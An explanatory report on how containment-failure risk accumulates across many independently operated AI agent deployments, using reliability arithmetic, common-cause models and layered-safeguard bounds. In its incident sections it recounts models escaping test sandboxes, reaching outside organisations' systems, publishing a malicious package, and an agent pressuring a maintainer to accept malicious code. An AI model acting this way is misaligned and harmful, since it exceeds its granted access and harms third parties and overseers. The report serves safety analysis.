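# How containment failures add up across thousands of independently operated AI deployments

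## Deployments, operators and what counts as a containment failure

Fleet risk is the chance that at least one of many separately run AI models gets outside the limits its operator meant to set. It has become a practical question because thousands of organisations now run capable models that can act on other computer systems, and these organisations vary widely in size, skill and caution.

Suppose that 5,000 organisations each run such a model, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a containment failure in any given year. Any one of them could reasonably call its own arrangements safe, since its staff will almost certainly never see a failure. But together the 5,000 accumulate 10,000 years of operation every two years, so on average one failure occurs among them in that time. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 39%.

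A *deployment* is one running installation of an AI model, together with its tools, permissions and network access. The *operator* is the organisation or person who configures and runs it. The *supplier* is the developer that trained the model and provides it as a hosted service or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The *fleet* is all deployments of comparable models, whoever runs them. One operator may run many deployments, but the example gives each organisation only one to keep the arithmetic simple.

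*Containment* means the technical and organisational limits on what a deployed model can reach and change, such as a firewall rule or a requirement that a person approve every payment. A *containment failure* is an event in which a model acts on systems or people outside the limits its operator meant to set. Bad advice is therefore not a containment failure, and neither is a model doing exactly what a criminal operator tells it to.

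The problem arises mainly with agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, repeatedly planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. An agent has four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it works under), the tools, and the environment (where it runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach). Each part is a possible point of oversight, and a careless choice in one can undo good work in another. The supplier trains the model, while the operator decides much of the harness, tools and environment.

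### How widely agents are deployed

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many deployments exist, because they count firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI of any kind at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. A working paper from the same bureau, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment, so the firms using AI are disproportionately large.

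Those figures include ordinary chatbots. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research institute RAND (Jackson, 2026), cites a Deloitte survey of firms that already use AI, in which almost a quarter used agents at least moderately and only one in five said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

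Traffic data describe deployments more directly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled almost a million tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from thousands of customers of Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other software uses its model, Claude. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. A single supplier already had thousands of such customers by early 2026, so a fleet of 5,000 is plausible. The percentages need careful interpretation because Claude classified the calls and busy deployments contribute more of them than quiet ones. Because of that uneven volume, the 80% figure does not give the share of *operators* with a safeguard in place.

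### Who holds which safeguard

When the supplier hosts the model, the operator sends requests to computers that the supplier or a cloud company runs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's generally released models come with classifiers, automatic filters that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity such as malware development. The operator still chooses the tools, permissions and network access, and the supplier sees little of these choices. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session of agent activity, and it cannot see whether a person later reviews the output.

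Even detection can be shared between the developer and the operator. Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model, because the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise in which the customer can keep the activity logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the logs for serious misuse and the flags go to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to look at them. The value of a warning then depends on how the operator responds.

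Some partners use a supplier's model with part of this protection switched off. Testers need this because a filter that blocks attacks also hides how well the model can carry them out. A subset of early-access partners also get this access for defensive work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can disable developers' cyber classifiers as a trusted partner, according to its *Incident Report*. The partner is then responsible for most of the containment. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its pre-release models this way to run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), by default without internet access, and to verify the configuration before each evaluation. It also asks them to have the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses under close supervision, and to watch every run live and be able to stop it.

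An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the supplier's involvement. The operator controls every safeguard that works while the model is running. The supplier cannot filter the model's traffic, watch for misuse or withdraw the copy. The supplier's only remaining influence is through the safety training in the weights, and that influence is weak. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a finding by Dev and colleagues that removing safety training from open-weight models is relatively easy compared with raising the same models' biological capabilities.

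| Safeguard | Hosted by the supplier | Run by a partner with reduced safeguards | Open-weight, on the operator's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier, but the operator can strip it out |
| Live filters | Supplier | Some or all off | Operator, if anyone |
| Logs and detection | Supplier, or supplier and operator together | Partner and supplier | Operator, if anyone |
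| Tools, permissions, network access | Operator | Partner | Operator |
| Power to withdraw the model | Supplier | Supplier | Operator only |

### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes a model can get out without breaking through any barrier, because somebody left a path open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt said that the models had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. Neither company knew, and the models got into the systems of three outside organisations.

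A model can also get through a barrier that is in place. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used a previously unknown software vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment and then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic separates these two kinds of failure when reviewing its own internal tests. It found no run in which a model broke the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to an external compromise. The distinction matters for prevention because checking the set-up before each run will catch most open paths but does little against a flaw that no one has discovered.

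Operators also remove some safeguards on purpose, usually because they find them a nuisance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some had probably replaced one form of supervision with another.

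Companies make similar choices about whole systems. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reported on a survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, run by the trade publication VentureBeat. In August, 56% of respondents either let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a steep drop in one month may be partly due to differences in who answered, but the practice is common on either figure.

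An operator that removes a safeguard has changed what it intends to allow, so the removal alone is not a containment failure. A failure occurs if the model then does something the operator still intended to prevent. It can also occur when an employee removes a safeguard that the organisation wanted to keep.

A model's misuse of access that its operator deliberately granted is a borderline case. In July 2026 AISI gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools for a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI wrote that this was "not a case of a model escaping", and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. But AISI plainly did not intend its agents to deceive strangers. It had not told them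 to avoid doing so, because its earlier experience had not suggested that the instruction was necessary.

In a discussion of what counts as misalignment, Großmann points out that intentions are not directly observable and are easy to reconstruct after the event, so almost any harmful result can later pass for an unintended one. AISI's failure rate was zero if only breaches of the technical isolation count, but 10 in 122 runs, or about 8%, if the count is of actions beyond what the staff had in mind. A definition based on the operator's intent favours the higher figure, but it works properly only where operators state their limits in advance. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to do this in every prompt, with instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries.

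### Rates, averages and the chance of at least one

A failure rate is a probability per unit of exposure, such as a run or a deployment-year (one deployment operating for one year), and it means little without the unit. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, or roughly one run in 23,500. At that rate, a deployment making 100 runs a year would fail about once in 235 years, while one making 100,000 would fail about four times a year. This rate should not be applied to ordinary use, because the models were working without their usual filters on tasks that called for breaking into systems, and Anthropic later found another incident in transcripts that the first search had missed.

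The expected number of failures is the average over many repetitions, and it equals the rate multiplied by the exposure. In the opening example, it is half a failure a year. Most years have no failures, many have one, and a few have two or more.

Two deployments fail independently if learning that one has failed leaves the odds for the other unchanged. Failures are roughly independent when two operators each mistype a firewall rule, but not when both run the same model with the same hidden flaw. With shared flaws, the average number of failures per year can be misleading. Suppose all 5,000 deployments share one flaw, which comes to light in one year out of 10,000 and makes them all fail together. The expected number is still half a failure a year, but the chance of any failure in a given year is 0.01%, compared with about 39% if failures were independent, and all 5,000 deployments fail in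 the year the flaw comes to light.

The type of harm determines whether the average number of failures or the chance of at least one is the better guide. Jackson lists fairly ordinary accidents, including agents that wiped a company's codebase. If the company has a backup, the damage stays local and its engineers can repair it. Each additional failure of this kind costs about as much as the first, so the expected yearly cost is the expected number of failures multiplied by their average cost. Jackson argues that this cost could grow large enough to cancel the benefits of adopting AI, even without a catastrophe.

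Some harms spread or can't be undone. In one of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. In the hour or so that the package was online, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company that had no connection with the test. Großmann mentions a worse possibility, in which a model copies itself and a single failure reaches many more systems. If the first such failure can do most of the damage, a second adds little, and an average over good and bad years is a poor guide to the risk. The useful figure is then fleet risk, the chance of at least one failure over the whole period.

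Severity matters here as well as permanence. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample looked irreversible, and gives the example of an email to a customer. No one can take the email back, but a thousand such emails do about a thousand times the harm of one, so the expected number is still the right measure for them.

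## How small failure rates add up across a fleet

The 39% in the opening example follows from a rule that engineers have used since the Second World War. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) credits it to Robert Lusser, who worked on the German V-1 missile. The first ten V-1s reportedly all exploded on the launch pad or came down early in the English Channel, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Lusser worked out that if a machine needs all its parts and they fail independently, the chance that it works is the product of the chances that each part works. A machine with 1,000 parts, each of which works 99.9% of the time, works 37% of the time.

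### The formula

For a fleet, "working" means getting through the year without a containment failure anywhere. Let pᵢ be the chance that deployment number i has at least one containment failure during the year, so that its chance of a clean year is 1 − pᵢ. If the n deployments are independent, multiplying their chances of a clean year gives the chance that all of them have one. Fleet risk is whatever remains:

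fleet risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one deployment fails is usually written as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that deployment i fails and ∏ means "multiply all the terms". Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the same formula for a single model that answers many queries. They call the chance that at least one of n answers shows some harmful behaviour the aggregate risk. In their experiments, this risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour.

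A simpler version is accurate enough for most purposes. When p is small, 1 − p almost equals e^(−p): for p = 0.01, the two numbers are 0.99 and 0.99005. Multiplying powers of e amounts to adding their exponents, so

fleet risk ≈ 1 − e^(−S), where S = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = Σpᵢ

S is the expected number of deployments that fail in the year. When every individual rate is small, fleet risk depends almost entirely on S. A hundred deployments at 1 in 1,000 and 10,000 deployments at 1 in 100,000 both have S = 0.1 and a fleet risk of about 9.5%. The approximation always slightly underestimates fleet risk. According to *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019), it works well when the sum of the squared rates is much smaller than S.

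| Failure rate per deployment-year | 100 deployments, 1 year | 100 deployments, 10 years | 5,000 deployments, 1 year | 5,000 deployments, 10 years | 100,000 deployments, 1 year | 100,000 deployments, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

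While S is below about 0.1, fleet risk is roughly equal to S, so a fleet ten times as large has about ten times the risk. Once S passes 1, at least one failure is more likely than not, and further growth mostly adds failures beyond the first. Running a fleet for ten years carries the same risk as running one ten times as large for one year, provided that failure rates stay constant and each year's outcomes are independent of the others.

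Nobody knows which row of the table describes real deployments. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a post by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives some idea of the risks other industries tolerate. Risk assessors in those industries usually state risks per year and round them to the nearest factor of ten. The highest annual risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. Each operator in the opening example would meet that standard if a containment failure were no worse than one death. The engineer knew of no major AI lab that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining from its work.

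Großmann argues that near-perfect behaviour may not be good enough, since even a very small failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses. By the formula, keeping fleet risk at 1% a year across 5,000 deployments requires an average failure rate of about 1 in 500,000 per deployment each year.

### The same arithmetic in computer systems

Operators of large computing services face this problem every day. *The Tail at Scale*, an article about services such as Google's search engine, describes a request that must collect answers from many servers and is therefore as slow as the slowest one. If a request needs 100 servers and each is slow once in 100 times, 63% of requests are slow. If it needs 2,000 servers and each is slow once in 10,000 times, almost one in five requests is slow.

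*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) tests the arithmetic against 11 months of records from two clusters at Meta. Servers in the larger cluster averaged about 6.5 failures per 1,000 days of running, or one every five months per server. A large training job stops when any one of its servers fails, so the average time to an interruption should shrink in proportion to the number of servers. The records closely matched this prediction for jobs on 4 to 512 servers. By the same rule, a job on 2,048 servers would be interrupted every 1.8 hours on average.

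Server failures are easier to count than containment failures, because each server runs all day and fails often enough to measure. An AI deployment's yearly failure rate rises with use, just as expected failures rise with the number of queries in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). A careful operator can therefore be riskier than a careless one. For example, a careful operator with a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per run and 100,000 runs a year has a yearly rate of 1%, while a careless operator with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and 100 runs a year has a yearly rate of 0.1%. Below, "worst operator" means the one with the highest yearly rate, whatever the reason.

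### A fleet with a few bad operators

Suppose 5,000 operators run one deployment each. Of these, 4,500 are very good, with a yearly failure rate of 10⁻⁵. Another 450 have a rate of 10⁻³, and the worst 50 have a rate of 10⁻². The rates are invented, but the calculation works the same way for any others.

The good operators contribute 4,500 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.045 expected failures a year, the middle group 0.45, and the worst group 0.5. The total, S, is therefore 0.995, and fleet risk is about 63%. The worst 50 operators, 1% of the fleet, account for about half of the expected failures, while the 4,500 good ones account for less than 5%.

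| Change to the fleet | Expected failures per year | Fleet risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 63% |
| Halve the rate of the best 4,500 | 0.973 | 62% |
| Make the best 4,500 perfect | 0.950 | 61% |
| Halve the rate of the middle 450 | 0.770 | 54% |
| Halve the rate of the worst 50 | 0.745 | 53% |
| Bring the worst 50 to the middle group's rate | 0.545 | 42% |
| Remove the worst 50 | 0.495 | 39% |

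Even perfect containment at nine-tenths of the organisations would barely change the total. Bringing the worst 50 up to a mediocre standard does almost as much good as shutting them down, and a regulator or supplier will usually find it easier to raise a standard than to close a business. Removing the worst 50 would still leave a large fleet risk of 39%, nine-tenths of it from the 450 organisations in the middle group. Removing those 450 as well would bring fleet risk down to 4.4%.

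Kokolis and colleagues found something similar among Meta's machines. Certain servers, which they call lemon nodes, caused job after job to fail even though they passed the ordinary health checks. The team identified 24 of them in the larger cluster, or 1.2% of its servers. The failure rate of large jobs fell from 14% to 4% after lemon nodes were isolated, but other things were changing in the clusters too, so some of the drop may have had other causes.

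The team could find its lemon servers because they failed repeatedly within weeks. It set its criteria from 28 days of records, using signals such as repair tickets and crashed jobs. Users had also been keeping their jobs off servers they distrusted, but their choices had little relation to which servers failed. By contrast, an AI operator with a yearly failure rate of 10⁻² fails once a century on average. Such an operator has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure, and one of the best has a 99.99% chance, so a clean record does little to distinguish them. Somebody would have to identify the worst 50 operators by examining their safeguards.

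### Known differences and shared uncertainty

Variation in failure rates between operators, with some at 10⁻⁵ and others at 10⁻², can be confused with uncertainty about whether the typical rate is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻². The two have opposite effects on fleet risk.

Known differences raise it slightly. Consider two operators who each have a 50% chance of failing. Both get through the year with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the chance of at least one failure is 75%. Now let one be at 90% and the other at 10%. The average is the same, but the chance that both get through is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance of at least one failure rises to 91%. In general, if two operators have rates d above and d below an average of p, the chance that neither fails is

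(1 − p − d)(1 − p + d) = (1 − p)² − d²

which is largest when d is zero. The arithmetic–geometric mean inequality extends this to any number of operators: among positive numbers with a given sum, the product is largest when they are all equal.

When the rates are small, d² is tiny and so is the effect. The uneven fleet of 5,000 has a fleet risk of 63.13%, compared with 63.03% if every operator had the fleet's average rate of about 1 in 5,000. The average rate is therefore good enough for estimating fleet risk, although it does not show which operators to improve. Differences matter more when an individual rate is large. If one operator had a 99.5% chance of failing and the rest had none, S would still be 0.995, but fleet risk would be 99.5%.

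Known differences in failure rates also make the number of failures a little more predictable. Tang and Tang report a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding that, for a given average rate, the number of failures varies most when all the rates are equal. Years with many failures are therefore slightly rarer in a fleet with uneven rates.

Uncertainty that all deployments share has a much larger effect. Suppose we know that 10,000 deployments each have a failure rate of 10⁻⁴. The expected number of failures, S, is 1, and fleet risk is 63%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the rate is 10⁻³ for all of them, perhaps because of a weakness in the model they share, and that otherwise it is zero. The average rate and S are unchanged, but there is a 90% chance that no deployment can fail, so fleet risk is only about 10%. If the rate is 10⁻³, the expected number of failures is ten.

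Fleet risk rises steeply at first and then levels off as the failure rate increases. Raising the rate from zero to 10⁻⁴ adds 63 percentage points of risk, while raising it from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ adds only 37. A small chance of a very high rate therefore can't make up for a large chance of a zero rate. More generally, the average value of a curve that bends this way is never higher than its value at the average input (Jensen's inequality).

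| What is true of the 10,000 deployments | Expected failures | Fleet risk | Expected failures if there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have a rate of 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 are known to be at 10⁻³, the rest at zero | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| Each has its own, independent 10% chance of being at 10⁻³, and is otherwise at zero | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| There is a 10% chance that all are at 10⁻³, and otherwise all are at zero | 1 | 10% | 10 |

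Uncertainty makes failures cluster only if the deployments share it. Separate uncertainty about each operator has no effect, as the third row of figures confirms. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make a related point in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, where they argue that agents built on one model have a common exposure that does not diversify away as the fleet grows.

Shared uncertainty also changes how risk accumulates over time. If the failure rate is known to be 10⁻⁴, a failure within ten years is almost guaranteed. If there is a 10% chance that the whole fleet has the bad rate, and the fleet stays bad or safe throughout, the ten-year risk remains about 10%, because a bad fleet would almost surely fail in its first year. If the fleet gets a new model every year, each with an independent 10% chance of the bad rate, the ten-year risk is about 65%.

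An analyst may know a failure rate only to within a factor of ten either way. Suppose all 10,000 deployments in a fleet share one rate, which is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³. The correct method is to calculate the fleet risk for each rate and average the results, which gives 58%. Averaging the three rates first and then applying the formula overstates the risk, giving 97.5%.

In real systems, the failure rate common to a fleet changes over time. In Meta's larger cluster, it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year. A driver bug was the main cause of failures for a time, and later a few servers with bad network links raised the rate. Some of the apparent increases came from new health checks, which detected faults that had probably been there all along.

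### Chance, attackers and harm that needs many failures

Adding up the rates is right when failures happen by chance and one failure is enough to do the damage. A different calculation is needed when an attacker can choose the target. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an intentional attacker chooses things that would otherwise be left to chance.

Suppose a criminal wants to turn an agent against outside systems and does not care who operates it. An attack succeeds 30% of the time against the 50 weakest of 5,000 operators and 1% of the time against the rest. A criminal who picks a target at random succeeds 1.3% of the time. One who can recognise a weak operator succeeds 30% of the time, however many strong operators there are.

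Removing 49 of the worst 50 operators would cut the risk of chance failures from 63% to about 40%, which is nearly the full benefit of removing all 50. It would not reduce the well-informed criminal's 30% chance of succeeding in a single attempt, because the criminal would attack the one that remained. Removing that last operator would cut the chance to 1%. The number of weak operators matters again if the criminal can make many attempts, because ten independent attempts on ten of the worst operators would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

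The weakest operator in a large fleet is also likely to be weaker than the weakest in a small one, because there are more chances for an extreme case. Jones and colleagues studied the equivalent problem for queries. They estimated how likely each of 100 to 1,000 test queries was to draw out a harmful answer, and used the ten highest estimates to predict the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their predictions came within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. A rival method that fitted a curve to all the test queries underestimated the maximum 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Although organisations differ from queries, this result is a reason to distrust estimates of the worst operators that are based on typical ones.

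Some harm occurs only if many deployments fail in the same period. An insurer may be able to pay three large claims in a year but not thirty. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls this problem accumulation risk, and its examples include an outage across a whole region and a court ruling that expands liability for many policyholders at once.

For harm of this kind, the ranking of the two fleets of 10,000 reverses. Suppose a disaster takes ten failures in a year. The fleet whose failure rate is known to be 10⁻⁴ has about a 1 in 9 million chance of disaster. The fleet with a 10% chance that every deployment is at 10⁻³ has about a 5.4% chance, even though it is much less likely to have any failure at all.

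When failures are independent, it is also easier to keep their number below the threshold for disaster. If a disaster requires five failures and S is 1, the yearly chance of disaster is 0.37%. Halving every failure rate lowers this to 0.017%, which is about 21 times lower, while the chance of at least one failure falls only from 63% to 39%. Shared causes, covered in the next section, can remove most of the advantage of independence.

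### When "weakest link" is the right description

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts from those whose reliability depends on the minimum effort. Only the second kind are weakest-link systems in the strict sense. The distinction affects where a given amount of work does the most good. It also affects who has a reason to pay for safety, which the later section on rules and insurance covers.

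The description fits a fleet well when an attacker can find the least protected operator and needs only one success. It also fits well when one operator's failure rate exceeds all the others' combined, even if failures happen by chance.

The uneven fleet of 5,000 does not fit it, because 50 operators are equally bad. Removing any one of them lowers fleet risk by less than half a percentage point, since the other 49 remain and the middle group contributes nearly as much risk as all 50 together. Improving the worst group helps in proportion to the number of operators in it that improve.

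The phrase "weakest link" is most misleading when every operator has a low failure rate. If each of 100,000 deployments has an annual failure rate of 10⁻⁵, none is a weak link, but the fleet has a 63% chance of at least one containment failure a year. Since no operator lags behind the others, the risk falls only if nearly all of them improve, if there are fewer deployments, or if someone adds a safeguard that covers the whole fleet.

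## Failures that share a cause or spread between deployments

Deployments do not fail independently if a single fault can affect several of them or if one failure can cause another. Reliability engineers distinguish common-cause failures, in which several units fail directly because of one root cause, from cascading failures, in which each unit that fails puts the remaining ones at greater risk. In lecture notes on nuclear risk assessment, Zio (2025) gives the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as an example of a common cause and the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America as an example of a cascade.

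### The beta-factor model

Nuclear plants rely on spare equipment, such as two pumps where one would do, but a cause that disables both pumps makes the spare useless. The *beta-factor model* is the simplest way to account for such causes. It attributes a share β of each unit's failure rate, p, to causes that disable all the units at once, and the remaining 1 − β to causes that disable one unit alone.

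A fleet of n deployments gets through the year without a failure if the shared cause stays away and no deployment fails on its own account, so

fleet risk = 1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)ⁿ

Changing β changes how the failures bunch together, but the expected number stays almost exactly np because each deployment still has a total rate of p. In the opening example, with 5,000 deployments at 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected number is half a failure a year whatever β is.

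| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Chance of any failure in a year | Chance of ten or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 1 in 6 billion |
| 0.1 | 36% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 4.9% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

When one failure in ten has a shared cause, fleet risk hardly changes, but a year with ten or more failures becomes about 60,000 times as likely. The last row shows the earlier case, in which all 5,000 deployments share a single flaw.

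Fleet risk falls in this table only because each deployment's failure rate is held fixed. In practice, a shared component usually changes that rate too. Suppose the 5,000 operators replace their home-made sandboxes with one commercial product. Each operator's own mistakes now cause a failure on average once in 100,000 years, but every year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flaw in the product makes all 5,000 deployments fail. The chance of at least one failure in a year drops from 39% to 5%, while the expected number of failures rises from 0.5 to about 5 a year. The product is a clear improvement if the first failure does most of the damage, but it causes about ten times as much expected harm as the old sandboxes if every failure is equally harmful.

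Nuclear regulators have enough records to estimate how often failures share a cause. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists estimates from a database of failures at American plants. For pairs of similar components, about 4.7% of failure events between 1980 and 1995 disabled both. Estimates from later periods range from 1.7% to 4.1%. An event that disables both components counts as two failures, so the share of component failures that had a shared cause (β) was about 9% in the early data and 3% to 8% afterwards.

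The beta-factor model assumes that every shared cause disables every unit, so it overestimates how often whole groups fail. In the same records, 25 of the 80 shared-cause events in pairs between 1995 and 2005 disabled both components completely. In groups of 16, only one event in 44 disabled the whole group. Ma reports in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that nuclear risk assessments now mostly use two more detailed models, the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models, which have separate parameters for two units failing together, three units, and so on.

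A shared cause that reaches only some deployments can be a more pressing concern for a fleet than one that reaches them all. If β is again 0.5 but each shared flaw reaches only 1% of the fleet, such flaws must occur once in 200 years to give each deployment the same yearly failure rate as before. Each one then causes about 50 failures. A year with ten or more failures is about a hundred times as likely as it was when shared flaws reached every deployment.

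The value of β for pumps is a poor estimate of its value for AI. Pumps of the same design wear out separately, but copies of a model have identical weights and so share any flaw in those weights from the first day.

### Layers of protection

A fleet has a failure if any one deployment fails, but a set of redundant safeguards fails only if all of them do. Shared causes make joint failure more likely, so they weaken the safeguards without any compensating benefit. Suppose an agent can do harm only if an automatic filter and a second monitoring system both miss the same dangerous action, and each system misses 1% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same action 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's misses come from a shared cause, this happens about 1 time in 900.

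In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together in one case in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven ways of making models safe against seven conditions in which such methods might fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these conditions. For example, a developer's unwillingness to accept the cost or loss of performance that safety requires can undermine several methods at once. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different circumstances to a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest.

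Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, derives a limit on what extra layers can achieve. Let γ be the chance of some condition that weakens all the layers at once, and let εᵢ be the chance that layer i misses a dangerous event when that condition is absent. In the worst case every layer fails whenever the condition occurs. Otherwise the layers are independent and their miss rates multiply, so

chance that all layers miss ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₖ

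With three layers at 1% each and γ at 1 in 1,000, the bound is 0.1001%. A fourth layer at 1% lowers it to just over 0.1000%. Adding layers cannot bring the bound below γ, so a developer who needs to guarantee a lower risk has to make the shared condition rarer. The true risk may be lower than the bound, since some layers might survive the shared condition, but a developer who relies on this has to show that they would.

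For two layers with miss rates ε₁ and ε₂, Eslamimehr also gives the exact chance that both miss, which is ε₁ε₂ + ρ√(ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂)), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Testers can estimate ρ by running the same attacks against both layers. If each layer misses 1% of attacks, a correlation of 0.3 makes a joint miss about 31 times as likely as it would be if the misses were independent. Eslamimehr expects layers to fail together when they share training data, a base model, definitions of what counts as harmful, or infrastructure.

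If other safeguards have the same blind spot, a flaw in a filter that protects the whole fleet therefore raises the failure rate of every deployment at the same time.

### Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

An obvious remedy is to use different models from different suppliers. Software engineers tried a version of this in the 1980s. Several teams wrote the same program separately, and the system took a majority vote of the results. If the teams' mistakes were independent, the vote would almost never be wrong.

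Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why the mistakes would not be independent even if the teams never spoke to each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

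chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on an input would be the square of their average failure rate. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic case the programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Suppose each program has a 50% chance of failing on a difficult 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs, and independence predicts that both fail on 0.0025%. In fact, both fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and a hundred times the prediction.

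In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 cases in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when only about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

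Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ, and the extra term is the covariance of the two patterns instead of the variance of one. The covariance can be negative if programs built with method A tend to fail on inputs that programs built with method B handle well, and the reverse. The programs then fail together less often than independence predicts. Diversity helps to the extent that the systems tend to fail on different inputs, and separate development alone does not ensure that.

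*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. As models improve, their remaining mistakes tend to converge. An operator gains some independence by choosing a different supplier, but probably less among the most accurate models.

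*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to correlated errors, but part of the gap may arise simply because weaker models can outvote the best one.

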